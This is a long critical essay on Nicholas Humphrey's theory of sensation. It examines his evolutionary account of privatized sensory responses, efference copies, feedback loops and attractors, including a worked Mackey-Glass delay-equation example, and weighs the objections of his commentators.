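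Apes show some sign of the same bias. Wells, McDonald and Ringland gave six gorillas and six chimpanzees at Belfast Zoo red, blue and green cloths, boxes and plastic sheets. They report in *Color preferences in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla) and chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* that the apes paid least attention to the red ones. This is weaker support, because the apes were choosing among objects, and attention to an object is closer to what Humphrey called interest.

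The monkey experiments are good evidence that a patch of light with nothing in it to identify can please or distress an animal. They do not show that the response comes before the sensation, because a monkey whose brain registered redness and then reacted to it would press the button in the same way. Humphrey's explanation in the 1970s was also rather different from the one he now needs. He pointed to colour's role as a signal in nature, on stinging insects, poisonous toadstools and ripe fruit. If that is why red disturbs monkeys, they are reacting to what red tends to mean in the outside world, which counts as perception under his later definitions.

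### The identity argument

In "How to Solve the Mind-Body Problem", Humphrey used the idea of sensation as action to argue that a sensation could be identical with a brain state. Suppose brain scans show activity in one patch of cortex whenever someone has a sensation of red. A scientist might then equate the sensation with that activity. She could have excellent evidence for this without knowing why it is true. Humphrey compares her to someone who has found that lightning always occurs with an electrical discharge, but cannot see why a discharge should appear as a flash.

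Humphrey thinks that nobody will understand the equation until it obeys something like the physicist's rule that both sides must have the same dimensions in mass (M), length (L) and time (T). Energy has the dimensions ML²T⁻², and speed has LT⁻¹. Mass times the square of a speed gives M × (LT⁻¹)² = ML²T⁻², so E = mc² passes. E = mc³ would give ML³T⁻³, so a student could reject it without an experiment. He extends the rule to identities in general. Mark Twain could be Samuel Clemens, because both are people, but he could not be Midsummer Day, which is a date.

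Many mental states can be described in the same terms as brain processes. A psychologist can describe remembering that today is Tuesday by its causes and effects, and a neuroscientist can describe a brain process the same way. Sensations seemed to be an exception, because nobody could describe the redness of red like that. Humphrey saw three options. One could deny that sensations are identical to brain processes and settle for a correlation, accept the identity and give up on explaining it, or redescribe both sides until they matched. He chose the third. On the mental side, he redescribed "having a pain" as "paining", and paining as issuing a command for an evaluative response at some place on the body, which a brain can do.

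Two things can have the same dimensions without being identical. Torque and energy have the same dimensions but are different quantities, and dimensions alone cannot show whether energy equals mc² or ½mc². Humphrey claims only that a mismatch in dimensions rules an identity out. If his redescription of sensation is right, it removes one reason for thinking that a sensation could not be a brain state, but it gives no reason for thinking that it is one.

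Humphrey defends the redescription by listing five properties that he thinks define the experience of sensation and finding each of them in an ordinary action.

| Property | A pain in the hand | A wave of the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | It belongs to the person who has it | It belongs to the person who makes it |
| Bodily location | It involves her hand in particular | It involves her hand in particular |
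| Presentness | It exists now, while it lasts | It exists now, while it lasts |
| Qualitative modality | It is a bodily feeling, unlike a sight or a smell | It is a wave, unlike a smile or a knee-jerk |
| Phenomenal immediacy | She is directly aware of the other four facts | She is directly aware of the other four facts |

A person's pain and her wave both belong to her, but so does her blush, and nobody blushes on purpose. Humphrey needs the stronger claim that she is the author of her pain. Pain does not seem like that, because she can't stop it when she likes, as she can stop waving. A sneeze would be a fairer comparison, and people generally feel that sneezes happen to them.

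The bodily location of sensations is better evidence for Humphrey's view. Many amputees feel pain in a missing hand, and some feel that they can move it. This is easier to explain if pain depends on a command from the brain than if it is a report from the hand, because the brain can keep issuing commands meant for a hand that is no longer there. But a brain that matched incoming signals to a stored map of the body could also produce phantom pain.

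Vision is the difficult case for Humphrey's claim that sensations are located at the sense organ. The philosopher Robert Van Gulick objected that the red of a Coke can seems to be on the can, not in him. Humphrey agreed in *In Reply*, his printed answer to the commentators, that it usually seems that way to him too. But he invited Van Gulick to walk up to the can until he could see only a red blur. Since the can has not changed, Humphrey argued, the change must be in the image at Van Gulick's eyes. He added that a sensation at the eye would grow as the eye came closer, shift when a finger pressed the eyeball, and change colour behind dark glasses, and that visual sensations do all of these things. This shows that visual experience depends on what happens at the eye, but not that it is about the eye, just as a photograph changes with the lens without being a picture of the lens.

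Presentness does little to connect sensations with actions, since heartbeats and digestion also happen in the present. Modality is the weakest of the five. A wave can turn gradually into a pat, and a pat into a push, but as Humphrey himself stressed to Rutt, no series of intermediates leads from a sight to a sound.

Immediacy is the property of sensation that most supports Humphrey's theory. People know what they are doing without watching themselves, and they know where it hurts without looking. Humphrey explains both by saying that a person knows these facts directly because she makes them true by acting.

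He also admits that pain is very different from waving, because it feels like something to be in pain and hardly like anything to wave. He attributes this to brain activity that circulates and prolongs the sensation of pain, and that is absent in waving.

### The commentators

Two commentators on the paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Natika Newton and Ralph Ellis, thought that Humphrey had underrated action, because acting, and even preparing to act, always feels like something. Humphrey partly conceded the point. He was already worried about the Necker cube, an example that the philosopher John Searle had put to him at a conference. This line drawing seems to flip between two orientations. The image at the eye stays the same, so the visual sensation should too, yet the experience changes. Humphrey suggested that seeing a cube prompts an implicit plan to take hold of it, that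 the plan changes when the cube flips, and that plans have a slight feel of their own. He called these feels "agentic qualia".

Humphrey applied the same idea to blindsight. A patient who senses that something is there may be feeling the beginnings of his own plan to reach for it. If so, the faint feeling that S.L. reported need not have been a visual sensation. Granting that plans can have a feel makes actions more like sensations, which fits Humphrey's analogy between them. But if a fleeting plan can have a feel, he has less reason to say that feel depends on the special circuits he reserves for sensation. To avoid this problem, he suggests that the feel of a plan comes from bodily sensation, or from the brain's model of the sensations that the movement would cause.

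The philosopher Andy Clark asked why knowing that one is the author of a response should feel like anything, when knowing that Paris is the capital of France does not. He proposed that a perceiver has direct access to the way she is gathering information, by sight or by hearing, and so is bound to judge that seeing and hearing are different in what they are like. Humphrey turned this down because he thinks that perception on its own has no modality. He cited a patient who had lost all feeling of touch in one arm but could still tell where somebody was touching it, and who said, when asked how, that he smelt or heard it. Helen, trained to reach for a flashing light, immediately reached for a clicking loudspeaker as well, and when the two were close together she sometimes reached between them. (An animal with dim but conscious sight might have done the same, if all it had learned was to reach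 for whatever stood out.)

Humphrey answered Clark's main question by saying that knowledge plays no part in his theory: "To feel just is to be the author of a certain kind of response." This is difficult to reconcile with his original paper, in which the feeling is "my reading of my own response". Without the reading, he cannot explain why a spinal reflex is painless. He could say that the woman with the severed spinal cord is not the author of her reflex, but then he would have to explain what makes someone an author. He conceded to Van Gulick that he still had a lot to explain on this point.

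Van Gulick's commentary, *Closing the gap?*, agrees with much of Humphrey's diagnosis but imagines a robot that generates responses to stimuli and monitors them. The robot would seem to satisfy Humphrey's conditions, but that alone would give us little reason to think it felt anything. Humphrey replied as a functionalist, someone who holds that a mental state is defined by what it does. He said that if a theory accounts for everything that distinguishes a person having a sensation of red, nothing is left to explain. He suspected that Van Gulick would be reluctant to accept any theory. This may be unfair, since Van Gulick allowed that he might see how the conditions are connected to feeling if he understood them better.

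Humphrey's reply does not discuss Carol Rovane's commentary, "Not Mind-Body but Mind-Mind", but it does discuss Stevan Harnad's, which rejected the whole approach. Harnad argued in *Correlation vs. Causality* (2000) that "paining" is just a gerund, and that turning a noun into a verb explains nothing. He also objected to Humphrey's description of the early animal as reacting with an "ow!" and wriggling "redly", because an "ow!" already implies a feeling, and without one the animal is simply wriggling under red light. He said he could easily build self-sustaining loops of the kind Humphrey describes, and asked why they should feel anything.

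Humphrey complained that Harnad's position makes no predictions and can never be tested, and compared him to the churchmen who said that God had only made life look as if it had evolved. Harnad responded that he would add feelings to the account once someone showed that they had a function. He is right that the 2000 paper does not show this. It explains why an animal would benefit from reading its own commands, but a circuit could read them, and the animal could act on the result, without feeling anything.

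## How sensory responses became private

Humphrey agrees that an animal could read its own commands without feeling anything, and he thinks animals did so for a long time before any sensation had a feel. In his account, a twitch of the skin evolved over many generations into a command that never leaves the brain. He uses this history to explain why nobody can observe another person's sensations, and he derives the feel of sensations from the brain circuit it produced.

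### From the skin to the brain

We can imagine a small, soft animal in an ancient sea, with red light falling on its left side. Humphrey does not say what red light meant to such an animal, but sea water absorbs most red light in the first ten metres or so. Red would therefore have been a fair sign of shallow water, where ultraviolet rays do the most damage, so we can assume that the animal does better if it shrinks from red.

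To begin with, the skin does everything. Cells that detect light make the cells beside them contract, and the left side pulls in. This protects the animal a little, but no signal goes anywhere else, so the animal has no information about the light that it could use for another purpose. Some living animals still have reactions like this. In 2015 Desmond Ramirez and Todd Oakley shone light on pieces of skin that they had removed from octopuses, and the pigment sacs in the skin expanded with no brain to command them. (Blue light worked best.)

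Later, nerves connect the skin to a ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells deeper in the body. A signal travels in from the left side, the ganglion compares it with signals from elsewhere, and a command to contract travels back out. The animal can now respond as a whole, for example by bending its body and swimming down. At this stage, only the muscles use the command.

Then the outgoing nerve gains a branch that carries an efference copy of the command to a second group of nerve cells. As with the sting, these cells use the copy as information about the stimulus, so the animal can take the light into account when it decides whether to stay.

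Humphrey adds a more specific benefit in *The Privatization of Sensation*, using Richard Gregory's phrase that sensations "flag the present". An animal that perceives the world builds a model of it from incoming signals, memory and guesswork, and the model can become inaccurate. The animal can check the model against a representation of what is touching its body right now.

By this stage there is a subject of sensation, because the animal represents the light as affecting itself. Humphrey does not think it is like anything to have the sensation yet. That special feel comes much later, from changes in the circuit. He agrees with the German logician Gottlob Frege that an experience needs somebody to have it, but he rejects the psychologist Euan Macphail's view that there can be no self without language. He suggests that sensory activity may create the self that has the sensations. An animal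 that issues commands about its left side, and reads them, is already treating that side as its own.

The animal's descendants move about more and rely more on perception. Some need to feed in shallow water, where shrinking whenever red light touches them now wastes energy and interrupts feeding. But natural selection cannot simply remove the command to shrink, because other cells now depend on the copy of it.

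The command no longer reaches the muscles on the left side. It ends in the part of the brain that receives signals from that side, on the brain's map of the body surface. An observer would no longer see the animal twitch, but the animal can still represent the same information as before. The command now also acts on the cells that prompted it, which closes a loop.

### Privacy as a result of history

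John Locke suggested that a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and that nobody could ever find out. If he was right, such differences would not affect survival, so natural selection could not explain why red feels as it does. Humphrey answers that sensory quality was public when selection shaped it and became private afterwards.

Humphrey compares the command's old form to the direction of clock hands, which go round clockwise because the shadow on a northern sundial does. A clock could show the time just as well if its hands went the other way, but by the time mechanical clocks replaced sundials, people had learned to read the time in one direction. His other comparison is that human blood remains more or less interchangeable with sea water because our fish ancestors needed it to be. This is wrong, because human blood is about a third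 as salty as the sea, and so is the blood of most marine bony fish. The clock is the better comparison anyway. Its hands keep their old direction because people depend on it, just as the cells that read the command depend on its old form.

On this view, sensory responses are private because of how they happened to evolve. A neuroscientist who could identify the commands in a living brain, and the part of the body each one was about, would be observing what any nearby animal could once have seen.

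But the fish would have seen only the twitch. The cells that read the command were inside the animal from the start, and they could have encoded it in many ways, so long as they distinguished red light from salt. Two animals that wriggled identically might then have represented red differently, which is Locke's problem again. Humphrey would answer that the quality of a sensation comes from the response itself, whatever code the reading cells use. That answer assumes that sensations are responses, so his account of privacy cannot be independent evidence for that claim.

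### What Humphrey changed

In the version he published in 1999 and 2000, Humphrey held that the role of natural selection must "sharply diminish" once the responses had moved inside. Because the responses no longer affected the outside world, selection could no longer shape them or the sensations that depended on them. They might drift somewhat, but they would still reflect their ancestry.

He now gives selection a much larger part. By 2017 he was arguing that phenomenal feel evolved because it changes how people value their existence. Closer To Truth's summary of the theory, which Humphrey checked in January 2024, attributes the developments after privatization to the advantages of having a "phenomenal self". On this account, some of the most important selection happened after the responses had stopped being outwardly visible.

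This makes the original puzzle less pressing. Nobody can see a memory either, but memories affect what animals do, so selection can favour a good one. If the feel of a sensation affects what an animal does, selection can shape it in the same way, and Humphrey does not need a public past to explain how. He might still use the history to explain why red differs from salt, and later selection to explain why either has such a remarkable feel. The two explanations are compatible, but in his 2000 paper Humphrey gave the first as the answer to Locke.

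Humphrey's accounts of the rewiring also differ. In his 2000 version, the commands retreated by degrees, reaching points further and further in along the sensory nerve until they formed a loop inside the brain. He told The Jim Rutt Show that every stage in the evolution of consciousness must have brought a benefit, as every stage in the evolution of the eye did. This is hard to show for the gradual retreat. Once the command no longer reaches the muscles, the nuisance is gone, and an animal gains nothing obvious from moving the end point further inwards, unless a shorter route saves time or energy. The later versions, in which the commands go to the brain's map of the body, could avoid this difficulty if the commands moved there in a single step, but Humphrey would then need to explain why the nerve should find a new target at all.

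Blocking the command would have been enough to stop the twitch, but it would not have sent the command to the body map, and without that step there is no loop. Mammalian brains block commands in this way during the stage of sleep in which people dream most vividly. The cortex goes on issuing commands to move, while the brainstem prevents nearly all of them from reaching the muscles. (When this block fails, people thrash about and act out their dreams.) Humphrey's best reason for the redirection is perhaps that the command still has to be about some place. If it no longer goes to the left side, it can go to a place on the map that stands for the left side.

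### Why keep the old command?

Humphrey argues that the animal went on representing red light by a command to shrink from it, rather than by a more direct signal from the skin, because the command already held the information. As with the sting, using it took only one extra branch.

This argument is persuasive for the simplest nervous systems, where choosing a response is the only evaluation. It is less persuasive once a ganglion weighs several signals before issuing a command, because a branch from the cells that do the weighing could deliver the evaluation without any motor command. Even small brains have signals of this kind. In 2009 Adam Claridge-Chang, Gero Miesenböck and colleagues taught fruit flies to avoid a smell by activating a handful of dopamine-releasing cells in place of an electric shock. A fly's brain can therefore register that something is bad without first issuing a command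 to escape. Unlike Humphrey's commands, those cells do not specify where on the body the bad thing is happening, but the sensory nerve already carries that information.

Humphrey can still reply that evolution often keeps a clumsy arrangement because other parts of the body have come to depend on it. But sensations have had hundreds of millions of years to switch to a carrier that takes fewer resources, and the pressure to switch would have grown once the commands had no other use. His account works only if the cells that read the commands were very hard to rewire, and he gives no independent evidence that they were.

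### What efference copies are known to do

Biologists have good evidence that nervous systems copy their own commands. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, describes the experiment behind the term "efference copy". In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt turned a fly's head upside down and held it there with wax. In the dark the fly moved almost normally, but in the light it circled clockwise or anticlockwise at random.

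In their explanation, when a normal fly turns left at speed *v*, the scene sweeps to the right across its eyes at speed *v*. A copy of the command to turn leads the brain to expect this sweep, and subtracting the expected sweep from the actual one gives *v* − *v* = 0, so the fly has nothing to correct. With the head inverted, the scene sweeps left instead, and the subtraction gives −*v* − *v* = −2*v*. The fly's brain treats an unexpected leftward sweep as a sign that something has spun the fly to the right, so the fly turns further left, which makes the error worse.

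Roger Sperry found much the same in fish whose eyes he had surgically inverted. In 2006 James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig traced a copy of the motor command in crickets to a single nerve cell that dampens the cricket's hearing in time with its own chirps. Even a worm needs a similar mechanism, because crawling stimulates its skin all over without making it recoil.

Humphrey therefore has good reason to suppose that a simple animal could send copies of its commands to other cells. But in all these cases the copy helps the animal discount stimulation it has caused itself, whereas Humphrey's animal uses the copy to find out about the outside stimulus that prompted the command. A nervous system could use a copy this way, but the fly and the cricket are not examples of it.

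Vallortigara, a neuroscientist at the University of Trento who takes Humphrey's theory seriously, noticed that the standard mechanism explains why a signal disappears when an animal moves, but not why an animal that is keeping still should feel something touch it. His solution is to compare two motor signals. He supposes that any touch on a finger prompts a small bodily reaction, which has its own efference copy. If a person reaches out and touches an object, the copy of the reaching command cancels the copy of the reaction, and she perceives the object without any sensation in her finger. If the object moves and hits her finger while she is still, nothing cancels the reaction's copy, and she feels the touch.

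This proposal makes predictions that Humphrey's does not. The most obvious is that people do not feel touches caused by their own movements, which looks too strong. Someone who walks into a table leg feels the collision, though her own movement caused it. Vallortigara could reply that the command to reach or walk cancels only the touch it would normally produce, which does not include a collision. But people also feel velvet when they stroke it, and stroking normally produces that touch. Touches that people produce themselves feel weaker than the same touches from outside, which fits partial cancellation much better than complete cancellation.

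### Telling the history apart from its rivals

Vallortigara adopts Humphrey's idea that sensory responses became private, and needs it to explain why people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, could still smell a rose. He thinks any animal with efference copies should be phenomenally conscious, though he would not expect sensation in animals that stay fixed in one place. Humphrey, however, thinks efference copies give an animal sensations without any feel. The two could agree on every detail of a fly's wiring and still disagree about whether the fly feels, so experiments on efference copies alone will not settle the question.

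Some critics think that the history hardly counts as science. McGinn, in *Getting the wiggle into the act*, his review of Humphrey's 1992 book, called the project bold and speculative but thought that the theory relied on obscurity and circularity. Thirty years later, when Humphrey had his amoeba "wriggle redly" again in *Sentience*, a reviewer for Leonardo asked whether anyone would call the passage scientific, and suspected him of projecting his own feelings onto the amoeba. The wording makes that suspicion understandable, but "wriggling redly" need only mean making whatever movement selection favoured in red light, and one can describe each step up to privatization in terms of nerves and commands, without mentioning feelings. However, none of these steps explains feeling, so if the theory is circular, the circularity must be in Humphrey's account of the loop.

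The objection that nobody could test this history is more serious. Octopuses still have reactions in the skin, worms have reflexes through a ganglion, and crickets have efference copies, but these separate parts do not show that one led to the next. There is much less evidence for the last two steps, in which the reaction becomes a nuisance and the command turns inwards. The distress of Humphrey's monkeys in red light, which made them urinate as well as fidget, might be a remnant of the old response, but it involves the whole body and could easily have evolved later for other reasons.

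If neuroscientists found commands in the human brain that go only to the body map, this would support Humphrey's claim about what sensations are now, but a brain could have evolved such commands without any ancestor that wriggled. To support the history, biologists would need something like the evidence that the bones of the mammalian middle ear were once part of the jaw. They can follow that change in fossils, and in embryos the same bones still begin to form beside the jaw. Nerve circuits rarely leave fossils, but related species may preserve different stages. If the cells that issue Humphrey's commands in a mammal correspond, in their development and the genes they use, to cells that make a fish or a lamprey flinch at the same kind of stimulus, this would support his account, because a theory of direct sensory signals would not predict it.

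## Feedback loops, the extended present and attractors

When the command to shrink from red light acts on the cells that prompted it, those cells prompt another, so the activity can keep circulating after the light has gone. Humphrey's 1992 book already included a loop of some kind, though McGinn summarised it as running from the core of the brain out to its periphery.

How long the activity lasts depends on how much of it survives each trip round the loop. Suppose that a trip takes 20 milliseconds. If half the activity comes back each time, it falls below a tenth of its starting level after four trips, or 80 milliseconds. If nine-tenths comes back, this takes 22 trips, or 440 milliseconds, and if 99 per cent comes back, it takes about 4.6 seconds. Natural selection could therefore have lengthened the response a great deal by making a few connections slightly stronger. (Humphrey's argument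 from warm blood depends on the effect of temperature on such loops.)

If each trip around the loop returns more activity than it started with, the activity grows until the cells cannot fire any faster. Humphrey told The Jim Rutt Show that feedback loops are either running or not, like a microphone too close to a loudspeaker, which howls until somebody breaks the circuit. This is one of his reasons for thinking phenomenal consciousness is all or nothing. But sensations cannot work entirely like the howl, because the taste of salt fades soon after a person rinses their mouth. Either the loop needs signals from the tongue to keep running, or some other circuit shuts it down.

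All this assumes that the returning command excites the cells on the map. In the fly and the cricket, an efference copy reduces the effect of incoming signals. If a redirected command did the same, it would tend to extinguish the activity that produced it. Humphrey's theory requires the command to excite the map, or to inhibit it only after a delay, since delayed inhibition can also keep a loop active.

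### The thick moment

Humphrey thinks that circulating activity explains why a sensation seems to last for a short stretch of time, which he called the "thick moment" of consciousness. In *The Thick Moment*, Humphrey (1996) compares it to Monet's paintings of Rouen cathedral. He says most painters before the Impressionists showed where a situation had come from and where it was going. Monet instead painted what was striking his eyes at that moment, using thick pigment and leaving the hands off the clock face.

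Humphrey worked this out while arguing with Dennett on weekend drives to Maine. Dennett held that if a sensation left nothing behind, not even a mental note that it had occurred, it might as well never have happened. Humphrey replied that he was having sensations at that moment, whatever became of them afterwards. He pictured the mind as a cinema organist who improvises music to suit a film playing at the surface of the body. In this analogy, the experience is the playing itself, and the organist doesn't have to produce anything further.

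However, an experience can seem to last without depending on brain activity that lasts, just as the words "a long wait" don't take long to read. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Postdictive perception and the consciousness finish line* (2020) discusses an illusion that Dennett used against the idea that a perception becomes conscious at one exact moment. Two spots of different colours flash one after the other, a short distance apart, and people report a single spot that changes colour as it moves across. They could not have seen the new colour before the second spot appeared, so their brains must have filled in the middle of the movement afterwards.

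Michael Herzog and colleagues found a longer delay. They showed people a line with a tiny sideways break, followed by a stream of other lines. If a later line had a break in the opposite direction, the two breaks cancelled out and people could not report either, even when they were up to about 450 milliseconds apart. Herzog thinks the brain gathers information unconsciously for nearly half a second and then produces an experience all at once. On his view, the moment seems thick because the brain represents its duration as part of the experience's content.

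Humphrey cannot easily dismiss this explanation, because he relies on the same principle. In the summary he checked for Closer To Truth, he separates a "sensory text", the information that the brain collects, from a "conscious reading" of it. He complains that researchers wrongly expect the properties of the brain activity to match those of the experience. If someone can experience red without anything in the brain being red, they can experience something as lasting half a second without anything in the brain lasting that long. He could instead claim only that the loop keeps the text available for long enough to be read.

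### What an attractor is

An attractor is a state or pattern that a system settles into from many different starting points. A marble dropped into a bowl, for example, comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started. The bottom of the bowl is a fixed point, the simplest kind of attractor.

After a gentle push or a hard one, the pendulum of a grandfather clock settles back into the same regular swing, because the falling weights replace the energy that friction removes. We can describe its state at any moment with two numbers, its angle and its velocity, and plot them as a point on a sheet of paper. As the pendulum swings, the point keeps going round the same closed curve.

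A system on a chaotic attractor stays within limits but never repeats itself exactly. Two paths that start almost identically soon diverge, yet if we plot both for long enough, they trace the same overall shape. The weather behaves roughly like this. Nobody can forecast a particular afternoon a year ahead, but we can be confident that London will not reach 60°C.

An attractor would help Humphrey's theory explain why red looks much the same from one occasion to the next, though the light and the state of the brain vary. If many starting states led to the same pattern of activity, the sensation would be stable. In *Only mammals and birds are sentient*, a forum summary of *Sentience*, ben.smith (2023) found it unclear how the stage at which a loop stretches the response differs from the later stage at which the activity becomes an attractor. Mathematically, activity that weakens on every trip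 around the loop dies out, and this silence is a fixed point that is the same whatever started the activity. To become the kind of attractor Humphrey has in mind, the activity must instead settle into a pattern that continues.

### A worked example: the Mackey-Glass equation

A shower with a long pipe has delayed feedback. Someone who finds the water cold turns up the heat, and when nothing happens she turns it up further. Then the water scalds her, and she turns the heat down too far. With a short pipe, the same corrections would soon make the water comfortable.

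A delay differential equation describes a quantity whose present rate of change depends on its value some time ago. Michael Mackey and Leon Glass published a well-known example in 1977, as a model of how the body controls the number of cells in the blood. The body takes time to make new cells, so the supply reflects an earlier count. With commonly used values, the equation is

dx/dt = 0.2·x(t − τ) / (1 + x(t − τ)¹⁰) − 0.1·x(t)

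Here *x* is the number of cells, scaled so that the normal number is 1, *t* is the time in days, and *τ* is the delay. The first term is the production of new cells, which depends on the number of cells *τ* days ago. The last term means that a tenth of the cells die each day.

When the count has been 1 for a while, production is 0.2/2 = 0.1 a day and deaths are also 0.1, so the count stays the same. If the earlier count was 1.1, production falls to 0.22/3.59 = 0.061, and if it was 0.9, production rises to 0.18/1.35 = 0.133. The body corrects errors strongly, but its correction depends on the earlier count, not the current one.

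To find out when this goes wrong, let *y* be a small departure from 1. Close to 1, the equation reduces to

dy/dt = −0.4·y(t − τ) − 0.1·y(t)

Krisztin, in *Global Dynamics of Delay Differential Equations*, a survey of such equations, sets out the general method for testing whether such departures grow or die away. At the boundary, *y* swings at a constant size, with a frequency *ω* that satisfies two conditions:

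- cos(*ωτ*) = −0.1/0.4 = −0.25, so *ωτ* = 1.82 radians.
- *ω* = 0.4 sin(*ωτ*) = 0.387 radians a day.

Dividing the first result by the second gives *τ* = 4.7 days. If the delay is shorter than this, the count returns to normal after a small disturbance, but if it is longer, the count begins to swing, with each swing initially lasting about 16 days. Computer simulations, notably those Doyne Farmer published in 1982, show what happens at even longer delays.

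| Delay | What the count does in the long run |
|---|---|
| Less than 4.7 days | Settles at 1 after a small disturbance |
| 4.7 to about 13.3 days | Repeats one cycle |
| About 13.3 to 16.8 days | Repeats only after two swings, then four, then eight, as the delay grows |
| More than about 16.8 days | Is mostly chaotic |

Only the delay in the equation has changed. The chaos appears in simulations, but when Krisztin wrote his survey nobody had proved that the equation produces it.

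Humphrey's *Getting the Measure of Consciousness* (2008) includes a picture of a chaotic attractor from a web page about the Mackey-Glass equation, which models blood cell production. He gives no equation or numbers with the picture, and he does not claim that the Mackey-Glass equation describes sensations. The example supports him in one respect, since it shows that a very simple feedback loop can sustain elaborate activity if its signals are delayed.

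It gives less support to his view that loops switch on all at once. The cycle is small just past a delay of 4.7 days and grows steadily as the delay lengthens. Whether a loop starts abruptly or gradually depends on how it is built, so Humphrey cannot conclude that sensations must be all or nothing just because they depend on feedback.

### Infinite dimensions

In the footnote to his 2008 paper, Humphrey writes that activity governed by a delay equation will typically have a "hyper-dimensional attractor". He told Rutt that such attractors can potentially have infinitely many dimensions. The number of dimensions here is the number of quantities needed to specify a system's state, which is two for a pendulum.

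Predicting a system with a delay takes far more than its present value, because what it does next also depends on its past. Suppose three people each have a blood count of exactly 1 today and are losing cells at 0.1 a day. The first had a count of 1 throughout the delay period, so her count stays the same. The second had a count of 0.8 at the start of that period, so she is making cells at 0.144 a day and her count is rising. The third had a count of 1.2 then, so she is making only 0.033 a day and her count is falling.

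To predict the count over the next delay period, we need its value at every instant of the last one. From that record we can calculate the next period, and from that period the one after. Krisztin formally describes the state of the system as a function over an interval one delay long, and this function has a value at each of infinitely many instants. Chueshov and Rezounenko (2014) likewise say that dependence on an earlier interval of time leads to infinite-dimensional dynamics even for ordinary differential equations.

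Humphrey's phrase conflates the infinite-dimensional space of possible states with the attractor inside it, which is often low-dimensional. In 1983 Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia estimated that the chaotic Mackey-Glass attractor has a dimension of about 2, like a surface, at a delay of 17 and about 7.5 at a delay of 100. *On the Computation of Attractors for Delay Differential Equations* (2015) presents a method for computing such attractors, based on a theorem that allows a finite set of measurements to represent an infinite-dimensional state.

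Many delay equations do not produce high-dimensional attractors. In *Unique Periodic Orbits For Delayed Positive Feedback and the Global Attractor*, Krisztin and Walther study a loop that excites itself while its activity decays, which makes it the closest match to Humphrey's howling microphone. In the simplest case that Krisztin's survey describes, the important states form a three-dimensional set, shaped like a solid spindle, with three steady states and one repeating cycle. Nearly every course within it ends at one of the two outer steady states. The elaborate patterns in the Mackey-Glass equation depend on a more complicated relationship, in which a higher count raises production up to a point and then lowers it. Humphrey would have to show that the brain's sensory loops have a similar relationship, so "typically" claims too much.

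### From a complicated pattern to a feeling

In 2008 Humphrey offered a hunch about how attractors might explain qualia. He suggested that states of mind seem immaterial because describing the attractors takes more than the usual four dimensions, presumably those of space and time. But an attractor's dimensions are not additional directions in space. A shop with a thousand prices has a thousand-dimensional state in the same sense. The Mackey-Glass equation describes blood cell counts using an infinite-dimensional state, yet blood counts don't seem immaterial.

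Humphrey could develop the hunch by supposing that some part of the brain monitors the loop but registers only its present level of activity, not its recent history. The same level would sometimes come before a rise and sometimes before a fall, so the activity would seem to that part of the brain to follow no rules, even though the complete pattern was lawful. This might help to explain why people find their sensations so hard to describe or account for.

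Unpredictability would still not explain why these patterns feel like anything. Gamblers cannot predict dice, but they do not think that dice have an inexplicable inner quality. ben.smith has the same difficulty with the book and wonders why these particular patterns should be phenomenal. He guesses that only they are persistent and complex enough to cross some threshold of feeling, but this does not explain why crossing it would produce feeling.

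Persistent activity is clearly not sufficient for phenomenal feel. When a monkey must remember the position of a light for several seconds, some cells in its prefrontal cortex keep firing until it can respond. Activity of this kind may help a person keep a phone number in mind, but by Humphrey's own account thoughts and memories do not have the feel that sensations do.

The fruit fly is an even harder case for Humphrey. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman watched a patch of activity move like a compass needle around a ring-shaped structure in a fly's brain as the fly turned. The patch stayed in place when the fly stood still in the dark. Recurrent connections sustain it, and neuroscientists regard it as one of the best examples of an attractor in any brain. Humphrey does not think that flies have phenomenal experience, so he needs the sensory attractor to have some additional property.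 He can point out that the fly's compass represents the direction it is facing, while sensations represent what is happening at the sense organs. But then what the activity represents explains the phenomenal feel, and the attractor only keeps the activity going.

Humphrey now explains phenomenal feel mostly by how the subject interprets the loop. In the summary he approved for Closer To Truth, phenomenal properties arise only at the stage of interpretation. This differs considerably from his earlier image of the cinema organist, whose playing needed no text and no final output. It also lets him answer Harnad's objection about self-sustaining loops, because he can agree that a loop on its own feels like nothing and say that the feeling depends on how the subject interprets it.

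But if phenomenal properties come from how the subject reads a signal, it is not obvious why the signal has to be so remarkable. A subject could in principle read a plain, steady signal as an inexplicable quality and be just as astonished. Humphrey's comparison with the Gregundrum, an impossible object, suggests an answer. The Gregundrum deceives people only because Gregory cut the wood in a particular way, and an attractor might likewise make the misreading easy for natural selection to produce and hard for the subject to correct. To make this more than an analogy, Humphrey would have to specify which features of an attractor lead to the misreading, and he said in 2008 that he did not know how the trick is done.

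### Loops in the visual brain

Humphrey cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene for evidence that the brain has suitable loops. Dehaene's 2014 book describes signals travelling back and forth between the primary visual cortex and areas further forward.

In a typical experiment by Dehaene, a word appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, with other shapes just before and after it. If the shapes are close enough in time to the word, people do not see it, though their visual areas respond to it. With slightly more time they do see it, and activity spreads to the parietal and frontal lobes, which send signals back. Dehaene takes this as support for the global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once. The theory treats about 300 milliseconds after the stimulus as a crucial point.

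The Dutch neuroscientist Victor Lamme puts the beginning of consciousness earlier. SelfAwarePatterns' *Recurrent processing theory and the function of consciousness* (2020) sets out his account as a sequence:

1. A signal enters the sensory areas and may go no further.
2. It sweeps forward through the cortex as far as the frontal lobes. It can influence later behaviour, but the person is not conscious of it.
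3. Higher sensory areas send signals back to lower ones, which sets up a local loop.
4. Loops form across much of the cortex.

Lamme thinks experience already occurs at the stage of local loops, while workspace theorists think it requires widespread ones. Humphrey's theory would fit more naturally with Lamme's, because it puts the loop on a sensory map. But Humphrey also thinks a sensation exists only if a subject reads it, and a local loop may have no reader.

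Some experiments have interfered with the returning signals directly. In 2001 Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh used magnetic pulses over V5, the motion area, to make volunteers see moving flashes of light. When they gave a further pulse over V1 a few hundredths of a second later, the volunteers often stopped seeing the movement. The earlier stimulation had reached V5 by then, so V1 seems to have been necessary for something that happened afterwards, most plausibly the return of signals from V5.

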